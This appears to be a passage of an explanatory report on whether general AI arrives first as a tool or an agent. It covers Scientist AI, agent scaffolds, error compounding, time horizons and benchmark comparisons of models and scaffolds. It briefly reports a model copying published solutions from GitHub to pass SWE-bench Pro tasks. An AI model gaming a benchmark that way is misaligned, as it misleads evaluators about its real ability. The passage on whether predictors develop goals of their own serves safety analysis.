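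The result depends almost entirely on the two numbers being multiplied, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors might not be independent, because a single mistaken belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause thousands of them at once.

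Another objection is that a system that can't search, experiment or use tools would lose commercially to one that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can do these things while the predictor stays non-agentic. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor estimates the consequences. This may well be safer than an agent whose goals are hidden inside the model, but the complete system pursues a goal over many steps, so it is an agent. Scientist AI would then be a non-agentic model inside an agentic system, and whether it counted as agentic AGI would depend on whether a question was about the model or the system.

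### Progress on Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). LawZero published the safety argument above in July 2026. It also announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

The claim that an AI can be both general and non-agentic still rests mostly on theory. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried its methods for weighing theories only in particular domains, with networks much smaller than leading models. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *Research* lists papers and a design overview, but no completed Scientist AI.

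Even LawZero doesn't plan to build only a tool. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions, although the paper's safety argument doesn't cover them.

### Who was right?

Karnofsky was right that very broad AI could arrive as a tool. The first widely used general models were useful without running projects of their own. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could write, explain and program in many fields, but it responded only when prompted and left the user to act on the answer. In *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes, Bostrom had warned that tools versatile enough to replace superintelligent agents might become agent-like through their own internal planning.

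But they didn't stay tools for long. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's post, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. By early 2025, according to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, the leading companies were focusing on general agents. By late 2026, agents were among their main products, and GPT-6 Astra could write its own scaffold and use it to win NetHack.

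Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, but the argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Gwern argued that a tool limited to a fixed set of data can't improve itself, yet models became remarkably general mainly by predicting text that people had written. But developers then went further by rewarding the models for good answers, which is closer to the training Gwern recommended.

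Language models also moved Karnofsky's switch between tool and agent mostly outside the model. He imagined a program with separate instructions for calculating and executing, but a language model only produces text, which a person can read as advice or a scaffold can run as a command. He was right that one system could work in either mode, but any customer with access to the model can switch it from one to the other, which made it much harder for the tool to remain the default.

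Yudkowsky was right that much of the world's software acts without asking, and that people struggle to check answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Gwern notes that people who rate language models' answers easily fall for fluent mistakes. But understanding what the user wants, one of Yudkowsky's four difficult parts, has turned out easier than he and his colleagues feared. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests sensibly, unlike the machine in an example used by people at Yudkowsky's institute, which floods a room when asked to fill a cauldron.

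None of this settles the original prediction, which was about AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right that the models of early 2026 were already AGI, then it arrived in systems that people used both as tools and as agents. Under METR's stricter definition, AGI hasn't arrived, and the first one will need to be able to run projects that last months.

The history suggests that developers are unlikely to keep a general tool for decades without turning it into an agent, unless regulation or a serious accident changes their incentives. This weakens one reason to expect a long gap between the two dates. A long gap is still possible if models learn to answer nearly any question long before they learn to keep a project going for months, because companies would then want to build the agent but not yet be able to.

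## How does a scaffold turn a model that answers into a system that acts?

How quickly a company could turn a general tool into an agent depends on what it would have to add. The simplest addition is a loop in which software sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action the model proposes, and adds the result to the record. If a loop is enough, a tool-AGI could become an agent within days.

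### The agent loop

The core of a scaffold fits in a few lines:

```
history = goal
repeat:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

Suppose an insurer values a museum's borrowed paintings at £2.4 million, but the museum's list adds up to £2.31 million. The curator asks an agent to find the mistake and correct it.

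| Turn | Action the model proposes | Result the scaffold adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the list and the insurer's quote | One painting is worth £10,000 in the list and £100,000 in the quote |
| 2 | Find the loan agreement for that painting | The agreement gives a value of £100,000 |
| 3 | Correct the list and add it up again | The new total is £2.4 million |
| 4 | Finish, and tell the curator what changed | None, because the loop stops |

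The model has no memory of turn 1 when it reaches turn 3. The £10,000 is in its input only because the scaffold has sent the whole history again. Each turn is an ordinary question and answer, and the curator could do the scaffold's job by copying every result into a chat window. Karnofsky's choice between displaying an action and executing it depends on the line of the scaffold's code that carries the action out.

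Turn 2 shows why this is more than a fixed script. The two documents conflict, and neither shows which is right, so the model looks for a third. A script that always copied the insurer's figures would have worked this time but would fail whenever the insurer was wrong. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent from a fixed script by whether its behaviour changes as its observations change.

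### What the scaffold adds and what it leaves to the model

Most scaffolds do more than run the loop, but each addition leaves some of the work to the model:

| Addition | What the scaffold does | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Runs searches and programs, sends emails | Choose a tool and interpret the result |
| Notes | Stores information outside the history | Decide what to save and when to reread it |
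| Sub-agents | Starts separate loops for parts of the task | Divide the work and judge what comes back |
| Checking | Runs tests or asks another model for a review | Work out what went wrong |
| Retries | Starts again after a failure | Try something different |

How much a scaffold gains from retries can depend on the model. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 97% of the time. To benefit, the system has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to write a program and there is a good set of tests, but harder when the task is to write the text for a museum wall. The attempts also have to be independent. If the model has misunderstood the task, it may fail all three times for the same reason.

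How much of the work the scaffold does, and how much the model does, can change. Guo and colleagues describe how developers first improved the instructions they gave models, then the information they supplied at each step, and then the software that checks results and recovers from errors. More recently, developers have trained models to plan, use tools and recover from errors themselves. A newer model may therefore need a simpler scaffold than an older one. Only experiments that swap scaffolds can show how much the model and the scaffold each contribute.

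### A good predictor in a loop

A language model starts out as a predictor, because it is first trained to predict how a text continues. Some writers on AI forums call it a simulator, since it can continue a text as a lawyer, a child or a fictional detective might. They use "oracle" for a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. One simple argument is that a good enough predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop.

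Suppose the history describes a competent curator's work on an exhibition, and the model correctly predicts the curator's next action. The scaffold carries out that action, which puts the museum in the same situation as if the curator had acted. The model then predicts the next action, and the process repeats until the exhibition opens. The system has done everything the curator would have done, so it is as competent an agent as the curator, even though the model only made predictions.

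The predictions don't have to be perfect. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of departing from the curator's choice at each step, the chance of any departure within 100 steps is at most 10%. Many departures would be harmless, such as writing to two lenders in a different order.

The model doesn't need goals of its own either, because the goal is in the history. Forum writers disagree about whether a very capable predictor would develop goals anyway. Some argue that a system general enough to predict well would also work out how to make the world easier to predict. Others reply that training fits the model to past data, so it would penalise a model that made a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. The dispute matters for safety, but the loop produces an agent in either case.

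The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to satisfy. People don't write down most of what a curator does in six months, so a model has few complete examples to learn from. The history may omit something the curator knows, such as which lender always needs a phone call. After the model makes a mistake, the history no longer looks like a competent curator's work. A pure predictor might then predict further mistakes, because careless work is often followed by more careless work. Developers can reduce this problem by also rewarding models for completing tasks, but then the models are no longer pure predictors.

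How far apart forecasts should place non-agentic and agentic AGI depends on which questions the non-agentic kind has to answer. Suppose the definition requires expert answers to every question, including "Here are five months of emails about an exhibition. What should the curator do next?" A system that meets it then needs only a scaffold to become an agent, so the two kinds of AGI should arrive almost together. If the definition covers only exam-style questions, a system could meet it years before it could run an exhibition.

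### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

Programmers tried the loop soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The best-known attempt, AutoGPT, came out that month. A user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 divided it into steps and chose commands for searching the web, saving files and running code. BabyAGI, another popular program from that spring, kept a list of tasks, worked on the top one, and had the model add tasks and reorder the list.

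These programs attracted a great deal of attention but rarely finished anything substantial. They repeated searches, switched to minor subtasks, and ran up bills until the user stopped them.

The loop was basically the same as the one above, so the model was probably the main problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed runs by an agent using a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later agent. The later agent adapted to its mistakes much better, while the GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Those runs didn't use AutoGPT, but its users had complained about the same behaviour.

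Memory was another problem. The standard version of GPT-4 could read only about 6,000 words at a time, so the history of a long task didn't fit. AutoGPT could save notes, but GPT-4 had to save the right ones and make sense of them later. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and give helpful replies, rather than to finish long tasks.

AutoGPT's failure shows that a loop can't make up for a model that doesn't detect when it is stuck. The failure is much weaker evidence about what the same loop can do with a better model.

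### Do small errors add up to failure?

One objection to the loop is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A month-long project could have thousands of steps, so even a very accurate model would seem unlikely to finish it.

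But the calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it makes a mistake on a share *p* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes in time, only *p* × (1 − *r*) of its steps do lasting damage. The table shows the chance of success for an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps:

| Mistakes it repairs | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
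| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent doesn't need near-perfect steps if it is good at noticing and repairing its mistakes. People work this way too. A curator who mistypes a date will usually see the error when rereading the email, or hear about it from the lender. But some mistakes are hard to undo, such as shipping a painting to the wrong country, and the model may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

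### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's measurements. METR gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that the results fit fairly well with a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

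Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If its 50% horizon is *T*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power of *t*/*T*. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
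| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

At the time, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, an agent's 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about four years after. Two forecasters who otherwise agreed could therefore give dates several years apart if one required much greater reliability.

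Ord thought the fit suggested that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. However, his model makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The curve's extra parameter, *k*, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as a task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

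So agents do better than the constant rate implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Very high reliability also became harder to predict. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and Ord says the data can't show which is right.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and 50% in each hour of a hard one. If there are equal numbers of each, the agent fails 30% of the tasks in the first hour. Most of the remaining tasks are easy, so the overall failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour, even though the rate for each task hasn't changed.

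Zhao also ran four experiments with two openly available models, asking for either a short series of steps or one twice as long. In all four, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when those steps began the longer task. Longer lists of information in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Multiplying the success rates from short tasks could therefore make an agent look better than it is. Ignoring repairs has the opposite effect.

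Long tasks might also be hard for reasons other than their number of steps. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. In a simple version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability *T* / (*T* + *t*), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. That is close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If Hilton is right, an agent may fail a long project because one part requires an ability it lacks, and making it more reliable at the other parts wouldn't help.

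### Can a loop with notes learn a job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his show, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, but his larger complaint was that they didn't improve. A human editor gradually learns what the audience likes, but a model loses most of what it learned about his preferences when a session ends.

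Patel compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, makes a similar comparison with people who can't form new memories, who are hard to employ for office work. But Herd is more optimistic, concluding that agents with memory will be so much more valuable that developers will keep improving today's limited memory systems.

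One reply to Patel is that a model can read everything a worker would have learned. Leading models can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, and in software much of what a new employee must learn is already in the code. This works less well for a museum, where perhaps nobody has written down why the director dislikes blue walls. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that longer histories and better notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, but it also describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note.

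Experiments with notes have had mixed results. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents extract short lessons from their own past runs. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 lessons raised its task completion rate by 9.5 percentage points. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found gains of 3.7 to 6.7 points on workplace tasks after one round of improving an agent's saved skills. But some methods tested in *Memory as Belief* (2026) did worse than having no memory, possibly because they retrieved notes that looked relevant but didn't help.

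A model might do better on familiar tasks because a note reminds it of something it learned in training. To rule this out, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. The table gives their average best score and how much they improved between their first few attempts and their last few:

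| Player | Memory of earlier attempts | Improvement | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | +0.3 | 54.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Complete records | +16.9 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | −5.1 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Complete records | +11.4 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Records it could review when it chose | +23.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Records it could review when it chose | +23.8 | 76.2 |
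| Top human | Their own | +21.6 | 84.3 |

The best agents improved about as much as the top human while their models' weights stayed the same, so a model run in a loop with records can learn something new. Complete records sometimes worked better than summaries, because an agent could go back to the evidence when a conclusion turned out to be wrong. But these were short games with a score after every attempt, whereas a museum may not find out for months whether its exhibition was any good. Agents also tended to stop exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked.

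Another reply is that developers could keep training a model while it works. Responding to Patel, one of the writers of *AI 2027* described adding a weekly, and eventually daily, round of training on data from the job. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people also learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but is improving at both. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* reports that a model with 27 billion parameters examined its graded answers, edited its own weights without ordinary training, and became 6.6 points more accurate on new problems. However, it had right and wrong answers to learn from, which Patel's editors often don't.

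Patel's objection is therefore reasonable only if it means that agents don't yet learn on the job as a person does over six months, not that they can't learn on the job at all. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work by 2032, while the *AI 2027* writer expected this by the end of 2028. Patel's date for an AI that could do his business's taxes from start to finish was 2028. That task takes a competent manager a week and requires an agent, so even he expected useful agents several years before ones that learn like employees.

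In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were paying to train models in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this would be pointless if models were about to learn them on the job. But companies might do it anyway to sell a better product in the meantime.

### Do language models lack agency altogether?

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis makes the more fundamental objection that language models mostly reuse solutions from their training data and a few close variations. Real agency means staying on course when a problem has become very different from anything in that data, and he thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5. If he is right, better notes wouldn't help much, because the model itself would lack the ability.

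He wrote that if language models had any "seed of true autonomy", the simplest AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. The need for ever more elaborate scaffolds and training suggested to him that the models had none.

In March 2025, Ruthenis made several predictions:

- Further increases in model size would bring only subtle improvements, including in GPT-5 and GPT-6.
- Rewarding models for correct answers would make them reliable at particular tasks, but they would fail outside those tasks.
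- In the 2030s, language models would be very useful tools, but current methods would not have produced AGI, broadly capable agents or autonomous engineers who do the work of ten.
- A different approach would probably lead to AGI in the 2030s.

He said he wasn't fully committed to these views, and that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might be wrong too.

Ruthenis's shorter-term predictions have done badly. GPT-6 was much more than a subtle improvement, although his prediction was about larger models, and some of GPT-6's abilities may come from other changes in training. Learn2Play tested models on rules they couldn't have seen, and the best models learned from experience. Ruthenis had also complained that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, but Astra later won NetHack. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. That isn't all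 of mathematics, but it is much closer to his exception than he expected AI to get.

That win also weakens his argument from AutoGPT, because Astra wrote its own scaffold. A scaffold that does little for one model may help a better one a great deal, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence more about GPT-4 than about language models in general.

It is less clear whether Ruthenis was wrong about tools. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work people planned, divided up and checked. Ruthenis had predicted that a senior programmer with AI would replace a team of junior ones, which could also produce a high percentage. In early 2026, Todd judged that models were very bad at managing longer projects, which fits the bear case better.

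Someone who still accepts the bear case could argue that training has only delayed the point at which agents lose track, from an hour to a day. Each extension might take much more training than the last without producing a general ability to stay on course. If so, growth in time horizons should slow well before agents can run projects lasting months. If time horizons instead keep growing at a similar pace for another few years, little of the bear case will remain.

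## How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold?

Moving a strong model from one good scaffold to another usually changes its success rate by only a few percentage points. A poor or badly matched scaffold can lower it by ten points or more, and with very small models the scaffold can determine whether the agent produces anything at all. Researchers have measured this by varying the scaffold, the model, or both. Their results seem to conflict because they compared different models and scaffolds.

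### Small differences between good scaffolds

METR mostly measures time horizons with scaffolds it wrote itself, and some people suspected that these were holding the models back. AI companies put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop, and for GPT-5 in Triframe, which uses several copies of the model at each step to suggest a strategy, propose actions and rate the proposals.

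Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One likely reason is that companies design these scaffolds for a user who often checks the work, while METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though nobody was there to respond.

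METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a related model that may work better with the Codex scaffold. It doubted that using that model would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would equal about seven months of progress at the pace METR reported in 2025.

Scaffolds also made little difference to office work in a test by Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on 100 tasks, such as building a financial model in Excel. The tasks took bankers five hours on average. The score is the weighted share of the bankers' criteria that the work met:

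| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0%, 12 minutes | 54.5%, 30 minutes |
| OpenCode | 53.2%, 12 minutes | 56.1%, 16 minutes |
| Goose | 52.9%, 15 minutes | 56.7%, 17 minutes |

The choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.2's score by about two points but nearly doubled its running time. The two models also scored within four points of each other, so the table doesn't show that the model matters more than the scaffold. It also doesn't show that all three scaffolds were good enough. In a separate assessment, the bankers rated none of the AI work on these tasks ready to send.

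*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in five scaffolds on 150 tasks that involved sorting scattered notes into folders. The models' average scores differed by up to 27 points, but no scaffold raised or lowered the average by more than 0.7 points. Three identical runs of one model and scaffold differed by up to 0.4 points, so some of the differences between scaffolds may be due to chance. The scaffold made the most difference for the lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose best and worst scores were 5.3 points apart.

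### What "0.3% of the variance" means

The most striking small effect comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, who repaired a widely used set of coding tasks and removed those they couldn't fix. They then ran three openly available models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
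|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%.

These percentages understate how much models and scaffolds matter, because each result is either a success or a failure and varies a lot for other reasons. If one scaffold solved 50% of tasks and another solved 60%, the choice between them would explain only about 1% of the variance in results.

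The comparison between 2.7% and 0.3% is more informative, but it depends on which models the researchers chose. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about equally good and solved nearly everything, so neither a better model nor a better scaffold could have added much. Inkling had more room to improve, and its solve rate was 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. Scaffolds also affected how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

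### Experiments with large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that agents' scores on long tasks can't be used to rank models unless people know which scaffold each one used. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the original version of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard scaffold. On a smaller coding benchmark, GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for coding, and 12% in a general-purpose one.

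The 9.5-point gain for Opus 4.5 is surprising because METR found no advantage for the same model in Claude Code. METR used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold, which may fully explain the difference. But the original SWE-bench Pro also had a flaw that could favour some scaffolds. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of these successes remained once they blocked GitHub. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark. If Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 better access to the web, some of its gain could have come from finding published solutions.

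Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models on 100 coding tasks, twice for each combination. Their minimal scaffold couldn't retry a failed action or shorten a long history. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
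|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. A different model came first in each scaffold, although Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by a single success in 200 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that the scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as the models. But they had chosen three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and had deliberately made the minimal scaffold poor. The experiment is good evidence that retries, checks and recovery can together add about ten points. It doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter eight times as much as models, and the researchers don't claim that the ratio is universal.

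### When the scaffold does the thinking

A scaffold can do most of a task without the model. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built a scaffold for a version of Battleship in which some of the information is wrong. The player has 40 shots and 15 questions to find the hidden ships.

The simplest version of the scaffold tracked where the ships probably were and fired at the likeliest square. It won 50% of 54 games. The next version also calculated which shot or question would narrow down the possibilities most, and won 74%. Neither used a language model. A more elaborate version used one on 4.3% of turns but won only 54%. That version also handled its questions differently, so the language model may not have caused the lower win rate.

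Without any of this machinery, Llama-4-Scout won no games, GPT-5-nano won 30% and GPT-5-mini won 78%, so a good enough language model did about as well as the planning software. With only 54 games, all these percentages are uncertain. The likely ranges for the two versions without a language model overlap slightly, although the paper says they don't.

The scaffold in this experiment is really a program for playing Battleship, much like the separate network for Montezuma's Revenge in the earlier example. It would be useless for organising an exhibition. Such software can greatly raise a score without making the system more general, so a forecaster should check whether a scaffold that did well on one task also works on others.

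Very small models need a different kind of help. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. They used 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files, and a program graded the files from 0 to 1:

| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
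| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

The smallest model scored slightly higher in Mingbird than a model six times its size did in OpenCode. However, Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird themselves, specifically for small models, and the smallest model scored only 0.50 and 0.43 when they repeated the test.

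They had expected Mingbird's main advantage to be that it checks the files before accepting that a task is finished, but turning those checks off made no clear difference. A rule that blocks repeated actions mattered much more for the smallest model. Without it, the score fell by 0.41 and the agent produced none of the required files on eight of the 18 tasks. AutoGPT's users had complained about the same kind of repetition in 2023, so a simple rule might have fixed some of its problems, although blocking a repeated action doesn't ensure that an agent finds a better one.

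A scaffold can suit one model and not another. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of its coding tasks in mini-swe-agent, the scaffold in which most of the small models got their lowest scores. That scaffold leaves almost everything to the model, including writing each command in the right format, which the small models often couldn't do.

### Gains from better models and better scaffolds

Guo and colleagues collected published results for many combinations of models and scaffolds. The table shows some of their figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

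| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (Anthropic's) | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's) | 4.1 |

Better models raised scores more than better scaffolds did. In mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of only about 100 lines of code, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The gap between scaffolds also shrank as the models improved. But these comparisons weren't controlled, because different people tested different sets of scaffolds and some gave the models more time to reason.

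GPT-4o got its best result with Agentless, which isn't an agent. It follows a sequence that a programmer chose in advance, finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair. GPT-4o did worse in SWE-agent, where it chose the steps itself. Opus 4.5 did almost as well with a very simple loop as with far more elaborate software.

The gap doesn't always shrink. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Guo and colleagues found a median difference of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffolds, among 20 models tested in at least three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Upgrading the model sometimes raised scores even more. In Codex, the score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5. A typical user would also gain less from switching scaffolds than the difference between the best and worst of several.

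*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently, using three models and two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. The study also used short questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each field. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical analysis explained, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

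This experiment has the opposite bias to the one by Zhang and colleagues. The models included GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model had to write its actions, so the scaffold was almost certain to have a small effect. The finding about reasoning is more useful because it links a model's ability to answer short questions with its success as an agent. But the experiment included only three models, so it can't show that training a model to answer better would by itself make the model a better agent.

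Ríos-García and colleagues then tried to help the agents by starting them partway through an earlier successful run. In routine work, such as building a program to predict the properties of materials, just one or two correct steps improved the results. When working out the structure of an unknown compound, the agents improved only if they received nearly the whole solution. A scaffold can often get a model started, but writing one that supplies good judgement at every step is much harder.

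### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers choose to compare. If they test similar models with very different scaffolds, they will find that scaffolds matter, and if they test very different models with similar scaffolds, they will find that models do. A language model can't act without a scaffold, and most scaffolds can't do anything useful without a model, so neither contributes a fixed share of an agent's ability. Researchers can only measure the effect of replacing one particular model or scaffold with another.

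The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. Sorting notes into folders requires little more than opening and moving files, which any reasonable scaffold allows. A scaffold can help or hinder command-line work more, because programs can run for a long time or print thousands of lines. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in a scaffold where 18% of its runs timed out, and 76.4% in one where 8% did.

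Researchers disagree about whether weak or strong models benefit more from a good scaffold. Small models benefited more in some of the experiments above, but Wang and Huang describe a comparison of five models in which the most capable one gained the most on the harder tasks. Both results can be true if a scaffold helps most when a model is close to succeeding. It would then do little for a model that is far from solving a problem, or for one that already solves nearly everything.

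A company can also train a model in its own scaffold, but models don't always score highest in their own company's scaffold. GPT-5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Codex (49.6%) than in mini-SWE-agent (33.9%). But the lowest result that Guo and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6 came from Claude Code, and the lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from Google's Gemini CLI. Outside developers who had tuned their scaffolds for this kind of work got higher scores. Training in a company's scaffold may still help in the everyday use the scaffold was designed for.

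A scaffold can change the cost of completing a task more than the chance of completing it, as Kimi K3's token use shows. This matters for forecasts because some definitions of AGI, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, limit the cost. A scaffold that halves the cost could bring the date forward even if the model solves no more tasks.

### How training moves skills into the model

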